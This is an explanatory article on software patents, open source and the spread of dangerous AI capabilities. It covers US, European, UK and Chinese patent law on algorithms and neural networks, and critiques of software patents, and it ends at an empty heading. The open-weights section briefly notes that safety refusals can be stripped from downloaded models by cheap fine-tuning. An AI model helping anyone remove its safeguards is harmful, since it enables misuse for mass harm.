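# Software patents, open source and dangerous AI capabilities

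## Patents, open source and the worry about dangerous AI

A software patent is a patent on a method that a computer program carries out. In artificial intelligence (AI), such patents can cover methods of training or running a neural network. Much of the opposition to them comes from people who favour open source, the practice of releasing software that anyone may use, study, change and share. Many of these people believe that nobody should own an algorithm. Some also fear that powerful AI methods will spread to people who would misuse them, for instance to make weapons or attack computer networks on a large scale. These two views are in tension, because a patent gives its owner a legal means of stopping others from using a method.

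### What a patent gives its owner

The United States Patent and Trademark Office describes a patent as a right to exclude others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. It does not give the owner permission to do any of these things. A company that patents a faster way to train language models can sue a rival that uses the method without a licence, but it may be unable to use the method itself because an older patent covers one of the steps or another law forbids the result. Granting or refusing a patent on a dangerous machine therefore does not change whether the machine is legal.

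The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, lists the usual conditions for a patent in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The invention must be new, meaning different from the prior art, which is everything already public before the inventor applied. It must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and it must have a practical use. It must also be a kind of invention that the law accepts as patentable. Lawyers call this last condition patent eligibility, and it is hard for algorithms to meet in many countries. A patent application ends with numbered sentences, called claims, that define what others may not do. In a lawsuit, the court compares the wording of the claims with the accused firm's product or process.

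A patent gives an inventor the right to exclude others from using an invention, and in return the inventor must teach the public how it works. The usual justification, which WIPO repeats, is that inventors without protection would either hold back from inventing or keep their results secret, since competitors could copy a published idea for free. Courts can enforce the duty to disclose strictly, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023). The drug company Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a certain protein, and it claimed every antibody that did the same. The Court unanimously held the claims invalid because anyone who claims a whole class of things must enable a skilled person to make and use the whole class. Amgen had given readers little more than a research assignment for the antibodies beyond the 26.

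A patent application can make a method public before anyone has the right to stop others from using it. Under *35 USC 122*, the U.S. patent office normally publishes an application promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date, but protection starts only when the office grants the patent. Applicants can opt out of publication if they certify that they will not file in a country that also publishes applications after 18 months, and the government can block publication with a secrecy order.

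A patent generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, though in the United States the owner must pay fees to keep it in force. Once the patent expires, anyone may use the invention unless another patent still covers it. Twenty years is a long time in AI, since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. A patent filed that year would run until 2037.

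Patent rights are also limited by geography, since no patent applies worldwide. The USPTO's *Patents* page states that American patents take effect only in the United States and its territories. An international treaty lets an inventor start the process in more than 150 countries with a single filing, but each country or regional office still decides whether to grant a patent. A company with only an American patent cannot use it to stop a laboratory in Paris or Shenzhen from training a model there, although it could act against imports into the United States.

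The patent owner, not a public authority, has to detect infringement, bring the case and pay for it, and the accused firm will often argue that the patent is invalid. The owner also can't easily exclude the U.S. government, which may use any patented invention without permission, though it owes compensation.

### Which right covers which part of an AI system

Patents are one of several rights that a developer can use, and no single right covers a whole AI system. The American chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, matches each component of a system to a right. A company that has built a chatbot, for example, has a training method, which is the procedure for adjusting the model until its answers improve. It also has the code its engineers wrote, the data from which the model learned, and the weights, which are the billions of numbers that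 training produced and that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

Copyright and trade secrets also matter here. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a work down, and it protects the wording but not the idea. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. It needs no registration and has no fixed term, but it gives no protection against a competitor who discovers the information independently or by taking a product apart.

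The table shows how the three rights apply to the chatbot under American law.

| Part of the system | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Only the text that describes it | Possible, if the method is eligible, new and not obvious | Yes, while it stays secret |
| Code | Yes, for the code as written | Possible for the method that the code carries out | Yes, while the source code stays private |
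| Weights | Unlikely; no court has squarely settled it | Unlikely for bare numbers | Yes, until release |
| Training data | Authors may own single works; an original selection may earn thin protection | Not for the data as such | Yes, for data that the company keeps private |

Copyright in code does not generally cover what the program does. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* points out that a competitor who watches a program run and writes a new one with the same behaviour generally does not infringe the copyright, and even gains a copyright in the new version. Of the three rights, only a patent lets someone control a training method after it has become public.

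Model weights are hard to fit into copyright law because people choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the individual numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a law article, compares the process to instructing a commissioned artist, which does not make the person giving instructions the author. The article distinguishes weights from ordinary programs, which also reach the computer as ones and zeros but derive from text that a programmer wrote. By mid-2026, according to Chambers, no American decision had squarely established copyright in model weights.

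European law may differ. The European Union has a separate 15-year right for databases in which a European maker has invested substantially, and a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, argues that weights could qualify. However, the right rewards collecting existing material, and training arguably creates the weights. Copyright holders in the training texts, rather than the developer, may also have a claim to the weights if these amount to a compressed copy of the texts, a reading that *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) develops.

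A developer cannot patent a piece of information and also keep it secret, because patents are published. It can, however, patent a training method and keep the weights and data confidential, and American law does not require an applicant to deposit the training data. A competitor who reads the patent then learns the technique but does not get a working model. Patents can also be hard to enforce, because the owner may never find out about a rival that uses the method only on its own servers. The blog post *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) gives this as one reason to prefer secrecy for much of an AI system.

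### Open source and open weights

Open-source developers deliberately give up most of this control. They publish their code under a licence that permits use for any purpose, including ones they dislike. Some licences add a copyleft condition, which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to do so on the same terms. Some also contain clauses about patents.

The label "open source" needs more care when applied to AI, because code alone is not enough to rebuild or even run a trained model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has published a version for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

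Most models that people call open source do not meet this standard. Their developers release open weights, which means the trained parameters can be downloaded, with or without the code, the data or an open-source licence. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) checked the Llama 3.2 licence against the open-source definition in *Open-Access AI*. They found that the licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited a list of uses, and that Meta did not release the training data. An outsider could adjust such a model but not retrain it from scratch.

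Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, study it, or fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of new examples). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says such models distribute power and make safety research easier, but also have greater potential for misuse. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Nobel and colleagues estimate that a determined person could do this for less than $200.

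A release also can't be undone. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A user on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers a re-upload of one of the deleted versions under the open-source licence that Microsoft's team had chosen.

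Sites of this kind can remove a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies as a real obstacle for casual users, but copies on private disks remain. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once or cut a user off.

Licence terms are a weak substitute for that control. Meta's licence prohibits military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as a sign that such terms are hard to enforce. The doubts about copyright weaken them further, since a licence may bind nobody if the developer does not legally own what it covers.

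This worries people largely because open models are close behind the best ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated the gap at less than a year, and the later Singapore document puts it at only several months. If that pattern holds, a dangerous capability, one that could help someone cause mass harm, could go from a company's servers to a public download within a year of first appearing. Specialists call this spread proliferation.

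### Where the two concerns collide

People often complain that software patents slow things down. Calvin and Leung (2020) suggest in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford working paper, that more patents make lawsuits more likely, and that lawsuits could discourage invention and hold back the industry's growth, especially since software patents are often broad and abstract. Delay would be a disadvantage for most technologies, but it could be an advantage for one that might help people kill on a large scale, because it could allow time to build defences. Someone who dislikes software patents because they obstruct programmers, but also wants dangerous AI obstructed, has to decide which matters more.

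One complication in this choice is that a patent that restrains competitors also publishes the method to everyone, including them. Another is that some objections to software patents are not about speed. Calvin and Leung mention AI researchers who regard broad theoretical methods as mathematical truths, which no one invented. For these researchers, showing that a patent delays something harmful would not settle whether anyone should own the method.

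Four views dominate the dispute:

- Opponents of software patents hold that nobody should own an algorithm, and that such patents burden the people who write software.
- Supporters of patents on AI methods hold that a temporary exclusive right rewards costly research and brings into the open what companies would otherwise hide.
- Some people worried about AI want to turn the right to exclude into a brake, with patent holders refusing licences to anyone who would build dangerous systems.
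- Others would leave patents aside and restrict the open release of models with dangerous capabilities, an exception that many defenders of open source reject.

Much of their disagreement is over four questions. Do patents slow a technology down, or do companies license or ignore them and carry on? Could a patent stop a particular dangerous system, given that it applies in only one country and depends on an owner who is willing to sue? Does patenting spread dangerous knowledge that would otherwise have stayed inside a company? And can a private patent holder act as a regulator, deciding who may build what and on which conditions?

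## How patent law treats algorithms and neural networks

American, European and Chinese patent law all exclude mathematics by itself but allow patents on some inventions that rely mainly on mathematics, though each sets the limit differently. In the United States, judges set it with little guidance from the statute. In Europe, it comes from a treaty that lists computer programs as unpatentable, then greatly narrows that exclusion in the next paragraph.

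### From Benson to Alice

Section 101 of the American patent statute allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, and does not exclude software. But the Supreme Court has long read three exceptions into it, for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The Court reasons that these are the basic tools of science and that a patent on one could block more research than it encourages. For algorithms, the relevant exception is usually the one for abstract ideas.

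The first software case to reach the Supreme Court was *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972). Two Bell Labs engineers had applied for a patent on a way to convert numbers from binary-coded decimal, in which each decimal digit gets its own group of four bits, into ordinary binary. For example, 53 is 0101 0011 in binary-coded decimal and 110101 in binary. The method was a short series of shifts and additions that a person could do by hand, and one of the two claims did not mention a machine at all. The Court refused the patent because the conversion had no substantial practical use outside digital computers, so a patent on using it there would in practice be a patent on the algorithm itself, a concern lawyers call preemption. The Court added that it was not ruling out all patents on computer programs.

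Nine years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court approved a patent on a process that relied on a well-known equation. The process cured synthetic rubber in a heated mould. The right curing time follows from the Arrhenius equation, which the patent application wrote as

ln v = CZ + x

where v is the curing time, Z is the temperature in the mould, C is a constant for the rubber compound and x is a constant for the shape of the mould. Manufacturers knew the equation but had no good way of tracking the temperature inside a closed press, so they often left the rubber in for too long or not long enough. The inventors measured the temperature continuously and fed the readings to a computer, which kept recalculating v and opened the press at the right moment. By five votes to four, the Court held the process eligible, because the patent would leave everyone else free to use the equation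 for anything except this way of curing rubber.

Between these two cases, in *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Court had rejected a patent claim to a method that used a formula to update alarm limits in a chemical plant. Flook's method produced a new number, whereas Diehr's produced cured rubber. Many lawyers have found the two decisions hard to reconcile, and lower courts later allowed patents much more freely than either decision had. In 1998 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears nearly all American patent appeals, upheld a patent on a computer system for managing mutual funds because the system produced a share price, which the court considered a "useful, concrete and tangible result".

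The Supreme Court then narrowed what could be patented. It decided four eligibility cases between 2010 and 2014, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court’s Patent Drought Leaves Key Debates Unresolved*, and the last, *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), still governs. Alice owned patents on a way to reduce the risk that only one party to a trade pays. A computer kept a shadow record of each party's account, allowed only the trades that the balances could cover, and told the banks at the end of the day which payments to make. All nine justices found the claims ineligible because using a trusted middleman to settle trades was an old commercial practice, and Alice had added only an ordinary computer doing ordinary record-keeping.

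The Court applied a test with two steps, which Fed Circuit Blog's *US Patent No. 7,679,637 LLC v. Google LLC* quotes from a later appeal:

1. Is the claim "directed to" something ineligible, such as an abstract idea? If not, it is eligible.
2. If so, do the other elements of the claim, separately or in combination, supply an "inventive concept" that makes it more than a patent on the idea? Telling the reader to carry out the idea on a computer does not count.

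### The search for a technical improvement

The justices in *Alice* declined to define "abstract idea" precisely. The Federal Circuit has since decided case by case, mostly by asking whether a claim improves the way a computer or some other technology works, or only uses a computer as a tool for something else. In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the court rejected Microsoft's argument that claims on a new way of organising a database in a single table were abstract. The invention had no new physical part, but it made the database itself faster and more flexible.

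Most owners of software patents find the standard harder to meet. GoTV, a streaming company, had patents on adapting content to a particular phone's screen and other capabilities. A trial judge found the claims eligible, and a jury awarded GoTV $2.5 million from Netflix. The Federal Circuit reversed the eligibility ruling (Puknys, Lanier and McDonnell, *“Template for Tailoring” Falls on Losing Side of Computer-Based Patent Eligibility Divide*, 2026). Judge Richard Taranto wrote that the claims sounded technical at first, but their terms had "broad meanings" that did not add up to a concrete advance in computers or networks (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Netflix Wipes Out GoTV’s $2.5 Million Patent Verdict on Appeal*, 2026).

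A patent owner sued Google, saying that YouTube infringed its patent on web conferences in which a participant could watch earlier parts of a meeting while it was still in progress. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit held the claims ineligible because their wording did not describe how the system achieved this. The owner petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the patent's description did explain how, in prose, in figures containing code and in an attached program listing. "If source code does not describe 'how,' nothing could," the petition reads, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Latest Section 101 Cert Petition Before SCOTUS Says CAFC Answered Two-Step Test* (2026).

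That petition also complains more broadly that the court used one observation, the lack of a "how", to answer both steps of *Alice*. If that is enough to fail each step, it no longer matters which abstract idea the judges have identified. The petition also argues that whether a patent explains enough is a question for a different section of the statute, which requires the challenger to bring evidence and the judge to settle first what the claims mean. This objection has some merit, because how much a patent teaches is separate from how broad its claims are. But a claim to every way of reaching a result covers methods the inventor never thought of, even if the patent describes one method in full detail.

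### Ordinary machine learning in a new field

In April 2025 the Federal Circuit considered machine-learning patents in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive held four patents on using trained models to schedule live events and create network maps, which specify the programme a broadcaster shows in each region. Its models learned from past data, such as ticket sales, and produced new schedules as conditions changed. The district court dismissed the suit because, according to Briefly's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, the patents relied on broad, well-known techniques running on generic computers.

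The Federal Circuit agreed. Recentive had acknowledged that it did not invent machine learning, and it argued that its contribution was applying the technique to a task people had previously done by hand. The court ruled that using an existing tool in a new field does not make that use patentable. Recentive also pointed out that its models trained repeatedly and updated their output, but the judges regarded this as an ordinary part of machine learning. The fact that the software worked faster than a human scheduler did not make it patentable either.

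The *Recentive* ruling covers many possible patents, since much of the AI industry applies known methods to new data. But the court limited its holding to claims that disclose no improvement to the models they use, and wrote that machine learning may well lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology. In its petition to the Supreme Court, reproduced in Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, Recentive objected to the requirement to disclose such an improvement. It also argued that the Federal Circuit had neglected preemption, the concern behind *Benson*. A patent on scheduling concerts leaves everyone free to use machine learning for other purposes, but the Federal Circuit holds that a claim can be narrow and still abstract. The Supreme Court denied the petition in December 2025.

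### DeepMind's method for learning without forgetting

*Ex parte Desjardins*, a decision by the American patent office, gives an example of an improvement to a model. The application came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and deals with a weakness of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on a second task changes the same weights it used to learn the first, which often destroys what it had learned. A developer can avoid this by keeping a separate network for every task or by storing all the old training data, but both take up storage space.

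DeepMind's researchers found a way to protect the weights that matter most to the old task while leaving the others free to change. They described it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017) under the name elastic weight consolidation. Training on the first task, A, gives each weight a value, θᵢ*. The method then estimates how important each weight is to task A, and trains the network on the second task, B, by minimising

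L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The first term, L_B(θ), measures the network's errors on task B, as in ordinary training. The second term, the penalty, squares the difference between each weight's new and old values and multiplies the result by Fᵢ, the importance of that weight to task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Suppose λ is 2, so the factor in front of the sum is 1, and one weight has an importance of 10 and another an importance of 0.1. Moving the first weight by half a unit adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the total that training minimizes. Moving the second weight by the same amount adds only 0.025. The network will therefore learn task B mostly through changes to weights like the second one, and the first will move only if that removes a large error.

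Many different settings of the weights would perform task A about equally well. The importance values come from a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each setting is given the training data. Computing this distribution exactly is impractical for a large network, so the researchers approximated it with a bell curve centred on the values that training had found. If the curve is narrow for a weight, a small change in that weight would damage performance, and Fᵢ is large. The patent claim follows the same steps but is broader than the formula. It covers training with a penalty based on importance values obtained from such an approximation, and does not require the penalty to use the squared distance.

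An examiner rejected the claims as obvious, and DeepMind appealed to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a body of administrative judges within the patent office. The board upheld the rejection and added a new one, finding the claimed subject matter ineligible for a patent. It reasoned that approximating a posterior distribution and assigning values from it was mathematical calculation, and that the rest of the claim described training on generic computer components.

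An Appeals Review Panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned the eligibility rejection on 26 September 2025. The panel accepted that the claims contained mathematics. Under the office's guidelines, however, an examiner must also ask whether the claim as a whole puts the mathematics to practical use, for example by improving a technology. The panel found that the claimed method improved how the model itself operated, because a single network could learn tasks one after another and keep its earlier skills, with less storage and a simpler system. It relied on *Enfish*, in which the court observed that many advances in computing consist of "logical structures and processes" and have no particular physical form (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). The panel also worried that the board's reasoning would leave hardly any advance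 in machine learning eligible, because every learning method could be called an algorithm and every computer that runs it generic.

The result is consistent with *Recentive*. The scheduling patents used a model without improving it to produce better schedules, whereas DeepMind's method changes how a model learns, whatever the task. DeepMind still did not get its patent, because the panel left the obviousness rejection in place. Squires's office presented this as an example of how the system should work, with the tests for novelty, obviousness and adequate disclosure limiting what can be patented.

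### Why the courts may see it differently

On 4 November 2025 the patent office made *Desjardins* precedential, which requires its own judges to follow the decision. The next month it announced matching changes to its examiners' manual. Neither step binds the courts. The Federal Circuit decides eligibility for itself as a question of law, and it held in *In re Rudy* (2020) that the office's eligibility guidance does not have the force of law. A company that obtains an AI patent under the new policy may therefore be unable to enforce it.

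The owner of two ride-hailing patents had a similar experience. The patent office's board had found revised claims eligible in a dispute with Lyft, and a lawyer for the office defended that finding before the Federal Circuit. Asked what the technological improvement was, the lawyer named a more secure rideshare service. According to Patently-O's *Two Voices on § 101* (2026), Judge Raymond Chen replied, "That's the result. What's the means?" The court reversed the board's finding.

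DeepMind's claims would fare better on that question because they specify a means, the importance-weighted penalty, but a challenger could argue that this means is itself mathematics. In *SAP America v. InvestPic* (2018), the Federal Circuit rejected claims on a better statistical method for analysing investments and held that even a brilliant advance is ineligible if it lies entirely within mathematics. Whether elastic weight consolidation is an advance in mathematics or in computing depends on whether one regards a neural network as a mathematical function or as a machine. *Desjardins* treats it as a technology that can work better or worse, while the UK Supreme Court, as described below, has called it a set of instructions for manipulating data.

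### The Supreme Court and Congress

The Supreme Court has so far declined requests to revisit *Alice*. The insurer and bank USAA held patents on depositing a cheque by photographing it with a phone, and juries had awarded it a total of $222.9 million from PNC Bank. The Federal Circuit found the patents abstract. In its petition to the Supreme Court, USAA argued that the exception for abstract ideas had spread from formulas and basic business practices to concrete technological processes, and that the lower courts were wrongly demanding an improvement to the computer itself. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026) reports that the justices refused to hear the case on 18 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Rideshare Company’s Bid to Revive Patents* (2026) reports that they also refused to hear the case on the ride-hailing patents that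 day.

On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court denied two more petitions about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). A denial sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agree with the decision below. In practice it leaves the Federal Circuit to set the law on patent eligibility, and that court has kept rejecting software claims. In September it reversed a trial judge who had upheld claims on calculating profitability (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). In October it agreed with the patent office that a computerised method for bartering groceries for silver and gold was ineligible (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Rejection of Pro Se Applicant’s Bartering Method*).

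Squires and many patent owners have called the case law confusing. The inventor in the YouTube case reports that the Federal Circuit's chief judge, Kimberly Moore, said at the hearing that she did not always know where the line between the two *Alice* steps lies. Yet Bloomberg Law cites a study by several academics who found that the trial courts and the Federal Circuit apply the *Alice* test predictably. Both views can be true, because a lawyer may be able to predict that a court will reject a scheduling patent without being able to state a principle that explains all the cases.

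Congress could replace the test altogether. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons introduced in its current form in May 2025, would abolish the exceptions that judges created and put a shorter list in the statute. The items that matter most for software are:

- a mathematical formula that is not part of an otherwise eligible invention
- a process that a person performs solely in the mind
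- a process that is substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic, unless nobody could practically perform it without a machine

The bill would also bar courts from considering, when judging eligibility, whether parts of a claim are conventional, which would remove most of the second step of *Alice*. DeepMind's claims would very probably be eligible, because they use mathematics within a process for training a machine. Recentive's patents would be a harder case. Event scheduling is a business activity that people used to do by hand, so a court would have to decide whether anyone could practically do it Recentive's way without a computer. Supporters of wider eligibility argue that the present rules discourage investment in AI.

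A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in October 2025, but it has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it without Tillis, who did not run for another term.

### Europe's two-stage approach

The European Patent Convention is a treaty among 39 countries and is separate from the European Union. Article 52(2) lists things that are not inventions, including mathematical methods, business methods and computer programs. Article 52(3) limits the exclusion to these things "as such". The treaty does not define that phrase, and most of European software patent law is an attempt to interpret it.

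The European Patent Office (EPO) interprets the exclusions from patentability in applicants' favor. Under its "any hardware" approach, a claim escapes the exclusion if it involves any physical equipment, however ordinary. For example, a method for scheduling concerts becomes an invention if the claim specifies that it is "carried out by a computer". American courts would regard this as a drafting trick, because under *Alice* adding a generic computer does not make an abstract idea patentable.

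The EPO is stricter when it judges inventive step, the European name for the requirement that an invention must not be obvious. Under its Comvik approach, a feature that is not technical in itself counts only if it helps to solve a technical problem. The approach is named after a 2002 decision about a mobile phone card with two identities, which let users charge private and business calls to separate accounts. Dividing the bill was a commercial aim, so the board of appeal did not count it towards inventive step. The board treated the aim as an instruction a businessperson might give an engineer, and asked whether the engineer would have found the technical solution obvious.

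The EPO's highest appeal body confirmed this approach in decision G 1/19 (2021), which concerned software that simulates how crowds of pedestrians move through a building. It held that simulations get no special treatment, favourable or unfavourable. Accurately simulating a technical object is not enough on its own, because the resulting numbers may have no technical use. The decision also describes an intermediate step between the eligibility test and the inventive-step test, in which the examiner sets aside features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character.

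Whether a neural network can be patented depends heavily on its purpose. Under the EPO's examination guidelines, machine-learning models are mathematical in themselves, whether or not they can be trained. A network that detects irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor is acceptable, but one that sorts documents only by their textual content is doubtful. An applicant may also succeed by adapting an algorithm to the internal workings of particular hardware.

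DeepMind's reasoning in *Desjardins* might not succeed at the European Patent Office (EPO). Mitsubishi Electric tried to patent a neural network with fewer connections than usual, which it said would need less storage and computation. In decision T 702/20 (2022), an EPO board did not accept these savings alone as a technical effect, because the smaller network was a different function and might not learn the same things. DeepMind could answer that its method also preserves performance on the old task, but it would still have to link that benefit to a technical problem.

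### A neural network before the UK Supreme Court

Britain belongs to the same treaty but for almost 20 years applied it in its own way. Under *Aerotel*, a 2006 Court of Appeal decision, examiners asked whether an invention made a new technical contribution, leaving out anything that fell under an exclusion. Five UK Supreme Court justices unanimously ended that approach on 11 February 2026 in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*.

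Emotional Perception built a system that recommends music and other media files likely to produce a similar emotional response. It trained a neural network to match measurable properties of a track, such as its rhythm and tone, with people's descriptions of how music feels. A UK patent office official refused the application because it covered a computer program as such. The High Court disagreed, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal. All three had used the *Aerotel* guidance.

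The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that a neural network is not a program for a computer in the ordinary sense because no programmer writes its weights. It read "computer" broadly enough to include analogue and quantum machines, and "program" as any set of instructions that a computer can follow to manipulate data. A trained network takes in numbers, applies weights and other operations layer by layer, and produces numbers. The justices concluded that the network is not itself hardware, because the same network can run on quite different kinds of hardware.

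The company won anyway. The Court dropped *Aerotel* and adopted the "any hardware" approach, partly because *Aerotel* had mixed the question of whether something is an invention with the separate questions of whether it is new and inventive. The claims passed the new test, which the Court called a very low hurdle, because a neural network can only run on some kind of physical machine.

The justices sent the case back to the patent office, so Emotional Perception does not yet have a patent. The office must first carry out the intermediate step from G 1/19 and then apply the remaining conditions. British examiners had never used that step, and the Court declined to define it further without hearing detailed argument. It also left British judges free to assess inventive step without following the EPO's method. An applicant may struggle to show that a recommendation system involves an inventive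 step, because whether a song suits someone's mood is arguably not a technical matter. The judgment therefore moves most of the dispute over AI patents to a later stage, where an applicant can lose on much the same grounds.

### China's examination rules

Article 25 of China's patent law excludes rules and methods for mental activities, and Article 2 requires an invention to be a technical solution. The *Guidelines for Patent Examination* of the China National Intellectual Property Administration, the country's patent office, apply both articles to algorithms. A claim to an abstract algorithm with no technical features fails under Article 25. If the claim has technical features, the examiner considers it as a whole and asks whether it uses technical means to solve a technical problem and achieves a technical effect.

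Revisions to China's guidelines that took effect in January 2024 made the rules more favourable to AI developers. An improved AI algorithm can now qualify without being tied to a particular field of use if it has a specific technical relationship with the internal structure of a computer system and makes the hardware work better, for instance by reducing data storage or speeding up processing. One example in the guidelines is a neural network training method that chooses between one processor and several according to the size of the training data. DeepMind's argument about storage would probably be more successful in China than at the European Patent Office, if the application explained how the method relates to the computer's operation. China also refuses patents on inventions that break the law or offend public morality, and guidelines in force since January 2026 apply this to AI.

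The table compares the treatment of four kinds of claim. A claim that passes must still be new and not obvious.

| What the claim covers | United States | European Patent Office | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula or algorithm alone, with no machine | Not eligible (*Benson*) | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Ordinary machine learning in a new field | Not eligible without an improvement to the technology (*Recentive*) | Eligible if it runs on a computer, but the new use counts only if it solves a technical problem | Eligible if it runs on a computer; later filtering still unsettled | Eligible if it solves a technical problem by technical means |
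| A training method that improves the model itself | Eligible at the patent office (*Desjardins*); courts may disagree | Eligible if it runs on a computer, but the improvement needs a technical purpose or a link to particular hardware | Eligible if it runs on a computer; later filtering still unsettled | Eligible if, for example, it makes the hardware work better |
| An algorithm that controls a physical process, such as curing rubber | Generally eligible (*Diehr*) | Eligible, and the algorithm usually counts towards inventive step | Eligible | Generally eligible |

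## The case against software patents

Opponents of software patents want different things. Richard Stallman, who launched the free software movement and founded the Free Software Foundation, wants governments to stop granting them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fights mainly against vague patents and patent trolls, firms that make no product and earn money by enforcing patents. In a letter to the Senate in July 2026, EFF (2026) and two allied groups defended the existing eligibility rules as "an appropriate balance", a position far from abolition. In *Patent Eligibility Restoration Act*, End Software Patents complains that EFF concentrates on trolls and neglects software patents as such. The economists James Bessen, Michael Meurer and Eric Maskin support much of the critics' case but draw more cautious conclusions.

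### Algorithms as mathematics

Many programmers see no reason why a compression algorithm should be patentable when Pythagoras's theorem is not. In *The Danger of Software Patents*, Stallman (2009) said that programs are made of mathematical components that behave exactly as defined, whereas engineers have to cope with "the perversity of matter". He added that a patent examiner can compare two chemical processes by the substances that go in and come out, but the same mathematics can take forms that look unrelated. He said this was why the US patent office granted two patents on LZW, a file compression method.

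Defenders of software patents answer that all engineers use mathematics, and that owning one application of a formula is different from owning the formula. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Diehr*, the rubber-curing case. The distinction is less convincing for a method that has no use outside a computer. Stallman complains that patent lawyers exploit it by listing the parts of an ordinary computer, such as a processor and memory, and calling the result a physical system.

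The economic case for patents does not depend on whether people invent algorithms or discover them. If finding a good algorithm is expensive and copying it is free, the finder may need a reward either way. The mathematical argument is therefore decisive only for those who think no incentive could justify owning a mathematical truth. Stallman comes close to this position when he says that economics alone cannot settle the matter, because a software patent restricts what everyone may do on their own computer, while a patent on a car engine restricts only carmakers.

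### Thousands of ideas in one program

Stallman puts most weight on the number of ideas in a program. A new drug might fall under a few patents, but a large program combines thousands of ideas, because a programmer can put one component inside another without worrying that it will overheat or corrode. If a program contains n ideas, and each has an independent probability p that somebody else has patented it, the chance of infringing at least one patent is

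1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that a program contains 1,000 ideas and that each has a 0.5% chance of being under patent. The program would infringe five patents on average, and its chance of infringing at least one would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. For a product with ten ideas, the chance would be only about 5%. This helps explain why Stallman rejects partial reforms, which he compares to clearing half the mines from a minefield. Cancelling half of all software patents would still leave the 1,000-idea program with a 92% chance of infringing at least one.

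In 2004 a lawyer studied the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and found 283 American patents that appeared to cover something in it. Stallman assumed that the kernel was 0.25% of the whole system and estimated that the system as a whole was covered by about 100,000 patents. He called the estimate very rough, and it is probably much too high. In *Software Patents and Literary Patents* he put the kernel at around 1% of the system, which would give about 28,000 patents. Neither calculation accounts for patents that cover many parts of a system.

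Linux nevertheless runs most of the world's web servers and every Android phone, so a project can survive even if it technically infringes patents. Most patent owners never sue. Bessen's slides *Patent Failure in the Digital World* report that 4.6% of software patents end up in a lawsuit, compared with 1.1% of chemical patents. At that rate, if a program infringed five software patents, the chance that at least one of them ever reached court would be about 21%, and the defendant might be someone else. These figures leave out developers who pay or give in after a threatening letter.

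Large companies reduce the risk further by cross-licensing, or letting each other use their patents. Stallman considers this part of the problem. He cites a 1990 article in IBM's own magazine, which estimated that access to other companies' patents was worth perhaps ten times as much to IBM as the royalties from its own nearly 9,000 patents. If an inventor tries to use a patent to keep IBM out of a market, IBM will reply that the inventor's product infringes several of its patents, and the inventor will have to trade. The inventor can then use the patent to stop other small firms, but not IBM. Free software developers are worse off still, since patent owners usually charge per copy and nobody can count the copies of a program that anyone may share.

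### Boundaries that are hard to find

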